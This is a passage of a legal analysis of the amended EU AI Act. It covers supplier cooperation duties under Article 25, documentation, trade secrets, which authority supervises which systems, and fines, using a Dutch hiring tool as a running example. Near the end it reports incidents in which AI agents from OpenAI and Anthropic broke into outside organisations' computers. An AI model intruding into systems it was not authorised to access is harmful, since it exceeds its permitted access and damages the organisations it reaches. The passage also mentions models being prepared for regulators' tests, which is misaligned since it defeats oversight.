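The initial provider owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The original opt-out mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation, so one could argue that the provider still had to cooperate in other ways. The 2026 wording mentions both the duty to cooperate and the duty to hand over documentation.

The opt-out cannot sensibly apply to a system that is already high-risk, because such a system cannot be changed into a high-risk one. The vendor of the retailer's hiring tool therefore has to cooperate after a substantial modification or a rebranding, regardless of its terms of service. The opt-out matters for Article 25(1)(c), which covers a customer giving a system a new, high-risk purpose.

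The opt-out is awkwardly worded because it begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and the same paragraph also ends the initial provider's role as provider. On a literal reading, a laboratory that opts out would remain a provider alongside its customer. It is much more likely that opting out removes only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, since the rest of the sentence refers only to those duties and recital 86 treats the opt-out in the same way.

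The opt-out has a strange effect when combined with paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft classification guidelines, which treats a broadly marketed assistant as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the listed uses:

- If the laboratory excludes those uses, an employer that configures the assistant to rank applicants becomes the provider. But the exclusion will usually also satisfy the opt-out, so the laboratory owes the employer no help under Article 25(2).
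- If the laboratory does not exclude them, it remains the provider, and there is no successor to help.

Under the Commission's draft, the cooperation duty would almost never benefit a company that repurposes a general assistant. It would still matter for narrower products, such as a CV database whose vendor has described a harmless purpose without forbidding others. If the Commission dropped paragraph 12, an assistant whose developer said nothing about recruitment could fall outside the high-risk class, but the developer could still owe cooperation to an employer that turned it into a recruitment tool.

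The opt-out therefore rewards a laboratory for excluding high-risk uses. If its statements consistently exclude them, the laboratory can avoid both the high-risk requirements and the duty to help customers who take on those requirements. It may also keep the subscription income from employers that ignore the exclusion.

A fair argument for the rule is that a company that has told its customers not to use a product for hiring has not agreed to support that use, and customers can choose another supplier. The argument is weaker if the laboratory knows that many employers use the assistant for hiring and does nothing about it, but Article 25(2) has no exception for that situation. A laboratory that promotes such use would have trouble showing that it had "clearly specified" the restriction, but one that merely tolerates it might succeed.

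### What the laboratories' terms say

The main laboratories had not excluded hiring in the general policies they published up to the end of 2025. They mostly allowed high-risk uses on conditions:

- OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas. These included employment, education, credit, insurance, migration and law enforcement.
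- Google's policy of December 2024 on prohibited uses of generative AI barred automated decisions that materially harm individual rights, in areas such as employment, if no person supervises them.
- Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 listed CV screening and hiring tools as high-risk uses. It required review by a qualified professional and disclosure that AI was involved, but only where the output reached consumers.

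A rule requiring human review of each hiring decision is not a statement that the system must stay out of the high-risk class. Under the Commission's draft, human review does not change the classification. On these terms alone, the three companies would have a weak claim to the opt-out, and paragraph 12 would probably make their general assistants high-risk.

The same terms are more favourable to a firm that builds its own hiring tool on a laboratory's model. The laboratory has set conditions for this kind of product, so it can hardly claim later that it never expected its model to be used in a high-risk system.

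Laboratories can rewrite such policies quickly, so a company that plans to use a model for hiring should read the version its contract incorporates and find out whether the laboratory can change that version without the company's consent.

### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully. Unlike paragraph 2, it has no opt-out. The standard for this assistance is the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

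Schnurr argues that suppliers should nevertheless be able to rule out high-risk use, for example in their terms of service. Such a statement would be evidence that the supplier never entered a contract about a high-risk system. It would not protect a supplier that marketed its product for high-risk use, or otherwise knew of and accepted that use. Schnurr bases this on proportionality and the freedom to conduct a business. Without a limit, duties designed for high-risk systems could extend to ordinary digital services whose suppliers do not know where their products are used.

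The proposal is sensible policy, but the text does not support it well. The legislators amended paragraphs 2 and 4 together, but they widened the wording of the opt-out in paragraph 2 and added none to paragraph 4. A court could reasonably conclude that they intended the difference. Microsoft and other companies that support the CERRE series would also benefit from the more lenient reading.

A laboratory can still refuse to supply a company that wants to build a hiring tool, because Article 25(4) regulates the terms of supply and does not force anyone to sell. If the laboratory sells access anyway and knows what the customer is building, a sentence in its general terms should not release it from its duties under that article.

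If the laboratory has opted out of paragraph 2, the employer in version 2 might also turn to paragraph 4 and argue that the laboratory still supplies an AI system and a model that are "used" in a high-risk system. The wording permits this argument, but accepting it would make the opt-out nearly useless, since the employer could demand much the same help under paragraph 4. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 should clarify which provision prevails.

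### Suppliers without a contract

Paragraph 4 assumes that the system's provider and the supplier deal with each other, but often they don't. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, is a general-purpose system that uses OpenAI's models. A company that builds a hiring tool on Copilot has a contract with Microsoft and perhaps none with OpenAI, and Microsoft may not have full information about the model. The same problem arises with cloud services that host other companies' models.

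Schnurr compares two ways to organise the flow of information. In a bilateral arrangement, the hiring-tool company makes a separate agreement with every supplier, including OpenAI. In a sequential arrangement, it deals only with Microsoft, which collects what it needs from OpenAI. The wording of Article 25(4) points towards bilateral agreements, but Recital 88 refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which may limit the duty to suppliers whose products the provider has integrated directly.

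Schnurr recommends the sequential arrangement because a provider may not know who all its indirect suppliers are. This is more workable, but Article 25(4) does not specify what OpenAI would owe Microsoft when Microsoft is not the provider of the high-risk system. The hiring-tool company would depend on their contract, which it has not signed and may never see. It should at least ask its direct supplier to promise that the necessary rights exist further up the chain.

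Agents make the problem worse. A recruitment agent may call a search engine or another web service while it runs, and the owner of that service may not know that the agent exists, so a written agreement is unrealistic. Most of these services are free to use but not open-source, so the open-source exemption does not cover them. Schnurr would apply the duty only where a direct contract concerns the high-risk system. The hiring company could also restrict its agent to services covered by such contracts, though this would make the agent less useful.

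### What to put in the agreement

On Schnurr's reading, a company's request to its supplier is legitimate only if the information is necessary for a specific obligation under the Act. At a minimum, the supplier should provide relevant information that the company cannot reasonably obtain itself. The more a component influences the system's risks, the more its supplier should have to disclose.

By this standard, the Dutch firm can ask a great deal of the laboratory, because the model does the scoring. It can ask how the laboratory tested the model, what may degrade the model's performance, and which logs the laboratory keeps of the tool's requests. It cannot expect the laboratory to measure accuracy on Dutch warehouse applications, because the firm can do that itself.

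Schnurr also distinguishes information that the supplier sends unasked from information that the customer requests. The first method suits facts that the customer would not know to ask about, such as an incident that another customer has had with the same model. The second suits questions that arise from the customer's own product. A good agreement for the Dutch firm would use both:

- a named model version, with notice and a test period before the laboratory replaces it;
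- prompt warnings about newly discovered failures and security problems;
- access to the laboratory's logs of the firm's own requests;
- a contact who must answer quickly after a serious incident;
- a procedure for cases where the laboratory cannot or will not supply something.

The firm has at most 15 days to report an incident to the authorities, so a laboratory's promise to answer questions about it within 30 days gives little help.

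### Open-weight models

Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Article 25(4) therefore still applies to the Chinese company in version 4, even though anyone can download its model for free.

Narrower open models, such as one trained only to extract dates from CVs, are probably still exempt under the amended wording. The first sentence of the paragraph now lists "AI model" separately from "components", while the exemption lists components but not models, so it could be read as no longer covering narrow models. But the exemption would not need to exclude *general-purpose* models if it covered no models at all.

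Articles 25 and 53 are hard to reconcile for general-purpose models. The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) can release the Chinese company from documenting its model for downstream firms, but Article 25(4) would still require it to make a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on the model. There may be hundreds of these firms, and the company doesn't know who they are.

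Schnurr's condition, a direct contract about the high-risk system, would remove this burden, because a standard open licence is arguably a contract but does not concern the Dutch firm's hiring tool. This would help open-source developers, but the exclusion of general-purpose models from the exemption would then have little practical effect. Read literally, paragraph 4 also puts the Dutch firm at risk, because it applies to both parties and the firm uses a model without the required agreement.

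A firm in this position can write to the developer and keep a record of any refusal. It could also get the model through a cloud company that will sign an agreement, although that company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

### Documentation for every model

Article 53(1)(b) is the only one of the three duties already in operation for a company that builds hiring tools. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and share it with companies that intend to integrate the model. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own obligations.

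Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, the applicable use policies, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs. The provider must also explain the technical means of integrating the model and describe the training data's type, origin and curation methods.

Annex XI, which lists the documentation required for the authorities, goes further than Annex XII. It covers the main design choices in training, the computing power used, and the methods for detecting unsuitable data and identifiable biases. The methods for detecting bias are among the most relevant items for a hiring tool, but Annex XII does not mention them. It also does not expressly require test results or a list of known failures.

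The Dutch firm can argue that the duty goes beyond the minimum list. The documentation must also enable the firm to comply with the Act, and a company building a high-risk system needs more information to do that than a company building a spam filter. A laboratory would reply that it writes one set of documents for all its customers. Article 25(4) is the better basis for requesting information that only high-risk providers need.

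The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for complying with Article 53. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to fill in a standard form for each model. The form marks which entries go to downstream firms and which go only to authorities that request them. Signatories also agree to publish contact details for requests and to supply, normally within 14 days, further information that a downstream firm needs to integrate the model and comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

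For a small firm, the right to ask follow-up questions may be more useful than the form. Schnurr suggests using the form as a starting point for agreements under Article 25(4), but notes that developers complete it for all models, including those nobody uses in high-risk areas. Some high-risk obligations will require additional information.

### Trade secrets

Article 25(5) states that "paragraphs 2 and 3" do not affect the need to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The reference to paragraph 3 is odd because that paragraph only sets out when a product manufacturer becomes the provider of a safety component, and it requires no disclosure. The clause omits paragraph 4, under which suppliers must agree on information and access.

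The omission is most likely a drafting error, which the legislators did not correct when they rewrote the surrounding paragraphs in 2026. A downstream firm is unlikely to succeed in arguing that the omission was deliberate and that a supplier cannot rely on trade secrets under paragraph 4. Under Recital 88, suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets", and EU and national trade secret laws apply whether or not the AI Act mentions them.

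The omission could still influence a dispute. Even for paragraph 2, the clause requires the parties to protect secrets but does not make secrecy an automatic reason to refuse. They can often protect secrets by limiting who sees the information and how. Under paragraph 4, the operative text requires the supplier to provide the information necessary for full compliance, and a supplier that refuses altogether can cite only a recital in its support.

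### Model contract terms

The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between high-risk providers and their suppliers. It is not required to do so and has no deadline. In June 2026, Schnurr still discussed the terms as something the AI Office might develop, and none seem to have appeared by early December.

The 2026 amendments also did not add the new words "AI model" to the sentence on model contract terms, which refers only to suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes". The AI Office should still be able to cover AI models, since they can count as components, but the omission is another sign that the legislators did not revise the article as a whole.

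The EU does have model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems, in a version dated March 2025. They cover the relationship between the buyer and the vendor of a finished system. A city council could use them to buy the Dutch firm's hiring tool, but they don't specify what the firm should obtain from its laboratory.

Model terms would help most with small firms' negotiations, because these firms could cite an official text instead of drafting their own demands. A laboratory could still reject the terms. A&O Shearman advises companies to review supplier contracts and arrangements between companies in the same group in light of the amended article. Firms that sign multi-year contracts now will need terms that still work after December 2027.

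### What developers disclose

The best public measure of openness among model developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

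| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The average in the previous edition was 58. Part of the fall may come from changes in the indicators and the companies assessed, so the two averages do not show exactly how much less developers disclosed. Training data was among the areas where companies were most secretive, and it is also where a downstream provider can do least by itself.

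The index counts only public information. A developer with a low score may give customers much more under a confidentiality agreement, and signatories to the Code of Practice need not publish the forms they complete under it. A high score also does not show that the information is useful for a particular hiring tool. But IBM's result shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most of its competitors do.

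The three companies with the highest scores sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may demand more documentation, or the companies may use openness to compete with better-known laboratories. Either would fit Schnurr's point that suppliers have a market incentive to support compliance. The largest laboratories scored lower, which suggests that this incentive is weaker when customers want a particular model for its capabilities.

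Evidence on bargaining power consists mostly of argument and experience. Punzi and colleagues expected laboratories to have the stronger position in contract negotiations, and their partner was a bank, which has more resources than most buyers. Schnurr warns that differences in power and information may prevent the parties from agreeing on everything, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most. A laboratory may then worry about its own liability and say as little as possible. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the terms that large and small customers obtain.

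### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to hand over everything. Weights, source code and details of data sourcing can be very valuable to a competitor, and a downstream firm may also be a customer of that competitor. Detailed performance figures can be commercially sensitive too.

Some information can also be misused. If a laboratory tells thousands of companies exactly which hidden instructions make its model raise an applicant's score, someone will probably leak them before the laboratory has fixed the problem. It may be safer to warn customers that the weakness exists, tell them how to filter CVs and give the details later.

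The number of customers is also a difficulty. If 5,000 companies build high-risk tools on one model and each sends questions that take three hours to answer, the developer needs 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time employees for a year. A large laboratory can afford this, but a small supplier of a specialised component could not, and might stop selling to high-risk customers. Schnurr expects uncertain or excessive duties to have this effect, and points out that AI could also bring large benefits in high-risk areas such as medicine.

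These reasons do not apply equally to everything a downstream firm might request. A laboratory reveals no secret by giving notice before it withdraws a model version, and it can send the same notice to all its customers. It could also list known weaknesses in particular languages in its public documentation. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the weights and for unpatched vulnerabilities.

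Schnurr proposes that the method of disclosure depend on how sensitive the information is. Suppliers would publish general facts, share more sensitive ones with individual customers under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. An independent tester could, for example, examine the laboratory's data on bias and confirm to the Dutch firm that the laboratory had carried out certain checks.

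The parties can agree by contract to use an independent tester. Sending the information to an authority instead of the downstream firm is legally harder, because Article 25(4) is meant to enable that firm to comply. Schnurr thinks guidance could allow it. But the firm would still have to sign the declaration of conformity, relying on evidence that only the authority had seen.

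## Who enforces these rules, and with what powers?

The AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if one company or corporate group developed both. If different companies developed them, a national market surveillance authority supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model. However, the AI Office supervises systems inside the largest online platforms regardless of who made the model.

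The original Act let the AI Office supervise systems that a company built on its own model. The Digital Omnibus made this competence exclusive and extended it to companies in the same group. According to recital 31 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission already had exclusive competence over models, and the legislators wanted more coherent supervision of the systems linked to them.

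### One maker or two

Article 75, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, leaves some systems with national authorities even if the same company made the model:

- systems related to products under the Annex I laws, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or regulated financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

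The exception for justice is narrower than the matching entry in Annex III, which also covers systems meant to influence elections. The AI Office would therefore supervise a tool for influencing voters if a laboratory built it on its own model.

Article 74 partly settles which national authority is responsible. A financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring system, and a data protection authority, or a body with similar independence, oversees systems for policing, migration and the courts. Each member state chooses the authority for hiring tools.

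| Case | Who supervises the system |
|---|---|
| Version 1: Dutch tool on a US laboratory's model | National authority |
| Version 2: the laboratory is the assistant's provider | AI Office for the laboratory, national authority for the employer |
| Version 2: the employer has become the provider | Probably a national authority |
| Version 3: US company's tool on another company's model | National authorities |
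| Version 4: Dutch tool on a Chinese company's model | National authority |
| A laboratory's own hiring tool on its own model | AI Office |

The AI Office's competence covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's group. In Version 2, an ordinary employer that uses the assistant therefore answers to a national authority, while the laboratory answers to the AI Office.

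If the employer deploying the assistant becomes its provider by giving it a high-risk purpose, the wording leaves it unclear whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the employer. National supervision fits the purpose of the rule better, because Article 25 treats the employer, not the laboratory, as the provider of the changed system, and the two companies are unrelated. The AI Office could also hardly inspect thousands of personnel departments. Read literally, however, the wording could put every such employer under the AI Office, because the laboratory developed both the model and the original assistant.

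Under this division, switching models can also change which authority supervises a product, even if customers notice no difference. If a software company sells an assistant that runs on another company's model and then switches to its own, the AI Office would replace the national authority as supervisor. Article 75 does not specify which authority supervises an assistant that sends some requests to the company's own model and others to a competitor's.

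Some general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose remain under national supervision. If the national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, Article 75(2) requires the authority to cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it.

### Very large platforms

The AI Office supervises any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the EU's Digital Services Act, and each has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a designated platform licensed the ranking tool from the Dutch firm and built it into its job pages, the AI Office would supervise the firm for that version. A national authority would remain responsible for the copies that the firm sells directly to employers.

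Under Recital 32, the AI Office starts in these cases with the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of platforms. The Commission may use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so an investigator may have to request the same document twice.

### A complaint about the Dutch tool

In 2028, an employer in Rotterdam rejects an applicant for a warehouse job after using the Dutch firm's tool from version 1. The applicant, who has a Turkish surname, suspects that the tool gives lower scores to people with foreign names.

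Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant can also complain to the Dutch market surveillance authority under Article 85. A complainant needs grounds to consider that someone has broken the Act, but doesn't need proof or a contract with the provider. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the applicant to an investigation or a decision.

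If the authority pursues the complaint, it can demand the technical documentation and the data sets that the firm used for training, validation and testing. It can also buy a subscription under a cover identity, as the EU's general market surveillance law allows, and upload pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. It can get access to the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted tests based on the firm's data and documents or found them insufficient.

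An equality body can also obtain the tool's documentation through the market surveillance authority under Article 77. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test. If the employer were a city council, the authority would also have received the council's fundamental rights impact assessment. The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

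Suppose the paired CVs show that applicants with Turkish names score four points lower on average. The firm replies that its instructions never mention names and that the difference must come from the model. The firm is still responsible for the finished tool, but the authority may want to know whether the laboratory had found the same bias.

The firm does not have this information, and the laboratory may refuse to provide it. If the authority still cannot obtain it after making all appropriate efforts, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office under Article 75(3). The Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. Under Article 91, the Office can demand the laboratory's documentation, including the methods for detecting bias that Annex XI requires model providers to record. If the documentation is not enough to assess the laboratory's compliance, the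 Office can evaluate the model.

This procedure lets the national authority obtain information about the model that the firm lacks the bargaining power to get. But the AI Office decides what is relevant, and 30 days is short if it still has to obtain the documents from the laboratory. The authority must also keep the information confidential, so the firm could face a decision based partly on facts about the model that it cannot see, although it has a right to be heard. In version 4, the Chinese company may never have written the documentation because of the open-source exemption, in which case the AI Office would have to request the facts separately.

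Under Article 79, if the authority finds that the tool breaks the rules, it must order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. The firm can't expect a laboratory to retrain its model in that time, but it can hide names before the model processes the CVs, or suspend the tool. It could also switch models, though that may be a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment. The firm must apply any correction to every copy in the EU, including those outside the Netherlands.

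If the firm does nothing, the authority must restrict or ban the tool in the Netherlands and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified and the other states must also take appropriate measures. If any of them objects, the Commission must decide within six months of the original notification whether the measure is justified.

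The authority can also act under Article 83 on a missing CE mark, declaration or registration, without first proving that anyone suffered discrimination. Under Article 82, after consulting the relevant equality body, it can require the firm to remove a risk even if the tool meets every requirement. The Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified.

The authority can have the tool corrected and impose a fine, but neither gets the applicant the job, and the AI Act provides no compensation. To seek compensation, the applicant would have to sue under discrimination or data protection law, where the authority's findings might help.

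### When the AI Office is in charge

If the same laboratory made both the tool and the model, the AI Office can act on the complaint directly. If the applicant goes to the Dutch authority instead, that authority can ask the AI Office to investigate, giving the facts and the provisions it thinks the laboratory infringed. The AI Office must reply within four months, either confirming that it intends to act or explaining why it does not. In the meantime, the Dutch authority can investigate the employer but not the laboratory.

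The AI Office has the general powers of a market surveillance authority and several more that the Omnibus sets out in Articles 75a to 75d. It can inspect premises, order the company to explain its system and require it to preserve data. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary. If the company does not comply with the rules, the AI Office can also make it pay the full cost of supervision and enforcement.

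The AI Office can end a case by making a company's commitments to change binding. If it intends to find an infringement, it must first send the company its preliminary findings. In its final decision, the AI Office can order corrections and impose a fine. It must publish the decision with the company's name, so an employer can learn that its supplier has broken the rules.

To make a company cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The phrase is badly drafted, but it almost certainly refers to average daily turnover rather than annual turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would then be about €1.4 million a day instead of €500 million.

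A few high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. If the AI Office supervises such a system, it is also responsible for that assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays. The biometric assistant that infers callers' emotions would be assessed this way if its provider had also developed the model.

### Two sets of procedural rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) governs model evaluations and proceedings to fine model providers. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. On 12 October, the Commission published a draft of separate rules for systems that the AI Office supervises, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to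 adopt the rules by the end of the year.

| | Models (Regulation 2026/1755) | Systems (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a fine | Five years | Five years |
| What restarts it | Any investigative action, such as an information request | Six listed investigative steps |
| Outer limit | Ten years, plus any time in court | Ten years |
| Who sees confidential evidence | Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | Outside advisers |
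| Other subjects | Access to models, independent experts, interim measures | Procedural safeguards |

The limitation period starts when the infringement ends. If a laboratory stops breaking the rules on 1 March 2028 and the Commission sends it an information request on 1 February 2033, the Commission has another five years from that request to impose a fine. After 1 March 2038, it can no longer do so, however many requests it has sent, unless court proceedings suspended the period.

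Under the rules for models, the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including access beyond what the laboratory's own employees have. It can also make the laboratory switch off logs that would show what the evaluators tested, so that the laboratory can't study the tests and prepare its model for them.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence of an infringement. A laboratory might challenge this power in court because the regulation rests on Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, which authorise detailed procedures for evaluations and fines but do not mention interim measures.

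A laboratory has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must let that provider give its views before adopting a decision to close the case. The Dutch firm would have this right if it complained that the laboratory had not supplied the documentation required by Article 53.

Such a complaint could be uncomfortable for the firm, which depends on the laboratory for its product. The laboratory's outside lawyers may see the firm's unredacted documents, although they must not show them to their client. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November, asks for stronger protection of third parties that give the Commission information about systems. It also asks for equal treatment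 on time limits, but broadly supports the draft's rules on access to evidence and limitation periods. The request for more protection is reasonable, because small suppliers and customers may be the only outsiders who know about a fault.

### The fines

Articles 99 and 101 set maximum fines. For most companies, the maximum is a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

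| Infringement | Fixed amount | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Duties of high-risk providers, importers, distributors and deployers; transparency duties | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |
| Intentional or negligent infringements by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million | 3% |

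For small and medium-sized companies, the *lower* figure applies to all fines under Article 99. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except when the fine is for a prohibited practice. If the Dutch firm has annual turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine for breaching its high-risk duties is €120,000. A laboratory with turnover of €20 billion could face €600 million for the same breach.

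Article 101 has no such reduction, so a small company that trains a general-purpose model could in theory be fined €15 million, which might be several times its turnover, though any fine must be proportionate. Article 101 also gives the Commission no clear power to impose daily penalties. It mentions them when explaining how to set a fine, but grants only the power to fine. The AI Office is therefore better equipped to make a laboratory answer questions about its hiring assistant than about the underlying model.

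National penalties may also differ more than the table suggests. The EU maximums for high-risk systems apply only to breaches of listed articles, and the list omits some duties, such as the employer's duty under Article 86 to explain a decision. Article 99(1) requires each member state to penalise every infringement, but the state decides how severely to punish those not listed. By contrast, Article 75c lets the AI Office impose the €15 million or 3 per cent fine for breaches of any applicable provision.

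### Can a supplier be fined for keeping quiet?

Under the original Act, a laboratory that withheld information from a downstream provider faced no EU-level fine under Article 99(4). That provision listed the duties of high-risk providers in Article 16 and those of several other operators, but not the duties to cooperate in Article 25. Member states could set their own penalties, so the laboratory's risk of a penalty depended on where the case arose.

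The Omnibus closed most of this gap. The new point (da) in Article 99(4), which appears in Osborne Clarke's edition, covers the "obligations of providers and operators pursuant to Article 25(2) and (4)". A laboratory that refuses to specify its assistance in writing can therefore be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its turnover. For an Annex III tool, this risk begins on 2 December 2027, when the duties start to apply.

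The provision does not clearly cover every supplier. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A laboratory that places a general-purpose model on the market is a provider. But a company that only labels data or supplies a narrow model for reading dates in CVs may be none of these, even though Article 25(4) requires it to cooperate. If so, any fine would depend on national law.

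It is also uncertain who would impose the fine. The AI Office supervises the laboratory's model, but its exclusive power under Article 88 covers only Chapter V, and Article 25 is in Chapter III. In version 1, the Dutch authority would therefore probably have to fine the US laboratory for breaking Article 25(4). The Commission could try to rely on Article 101, which covers infringements of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", but the laboratory would object that this phrase means only the provisions on models. If the laboratory instead refused to help an employer that had repurposed its assistant, the breach would concern a system that the laboratory built on its own model, so the AI Office would be the more likely enforcer.

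Because Article 25(4) binds both parties, an authority could also fine the Dutch firm under point (da) for not having an agreement. This is a real risk in version 4, where the Chinese company may never sign one. Article 99(7) requires the authority to consider how far the firm was responsible and whether it acted intentionally or negligently, so a record of its attempts to get an agreement would matter.

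### Tools already on the market

Article 111(2) limits enforcement by largely exempting older tools from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If the Dutch firm had lawfully sold its first copy in November 2027, a month before the Annex III duties began, it could keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment.

The exemption covers operators, including deployers, so an employer that uses an old tool would have no duty under Article 26 to tell applicants about it. The prohibitions in Article 5 still apply, as do discrimination and data protection law. An old tool used by a city council must comply by August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

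For products built on frontier models, much depends on whether replacing the model is a "significant change" in design. The Omnibus does not resolve this. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines. That definition compares the change with what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, but an old tool never had one, so the remaining test is whether the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the tool's purpose.

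In the Dutch firm's tool, the model reads every CV and produces every score. If the firm changed models, it would have to repeat its tests of accuracy, bias and robustness, because it could learn little about the new tool from the old results. A provider could argue that the model is only a component, since the tool still ranks applicants, the instructions and screens are the same, and the provider may have switched only because the laboratory withdrew the old version.

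On this reasoning, switching to another laboratory's model, or to a new generation that noticeably changes the rankings, should end the exemption, but a security fix that leaves the results unchanged should not. Routine updates between these extremes are harder to judge, especially when a laboratory changes the model behind an interface without telling its customers. To rely on the exemption, a firm would need to record the model version and repeat a fixed set of tests after each update.

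If authorities accept this reading, a firm that rents its model will probably lose the exemption within a few years, when the laboratory withdraws the version the firm uses. A firm with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep the same design, and therefore the exemption, for as long as it likes, which gives it a reason to stay on an old model even after safer ones become available.

### Who is ready to act?

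National preparations started badly, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified a single point of contact, according to the Parliament briefing. Naming one doesn't show that an authority can test a hiring tool, which takes people who understand machine learning, employment practice and discrimination law. The first mandatory EU review of national authorities' staff, money and technical resources is due by 2 August 2028, eight months after the Annex III duties begin.

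Member states have done some coordination through the AI Board. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that the Board's agenda for 17 September 2026 included market surveillance cooperation and assessments before sale. At its next meeting, on 18 November, member states shared their experiences of market surveillance, according to Uuk. These meetings can help authorities interpret the rules consistently, but authorities still need inspectors.

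The AI Office has been more active, though its known cases concern models. Its first requests for information, sent on 24 August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Article 75a lets a company decline a simple request about a system, but Article 91 requires a model provider to answer.

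These requests followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating both companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November, the Commission asked them how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed since.

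According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. A firm that cannot get Article 53 documentation from the laboratory that made its model can already use the reporting channel, a year before the firm's own high-risk duties begin.

The AI Office will supervise hiring tools, assistants and platform features as well as the most capable models. Under Recital 29, the Commission should give it enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the recital sets no minimum number of staff, and funding depends on the EU's budget procedure. A complaint about a CV-ranking assistant may have to wait if the office is also dealing with a serious incident at an AI laboratory.

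## What can the EU do about a provider outside its borders?

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems or models in the EU. Enforcing it against companies outside the EU is harder, because an EU authority can search offices and seize money only inside the EU. Its power over a foreign provider therefore depends mostly on what the provider has there, such as offices, assets or customers.

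### Whom the Act covers

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service there, wherever the providers are based. The US software company in version 3 of the running example is covered because it sells its ranking tool to employers in the EU, although it has no presence there.

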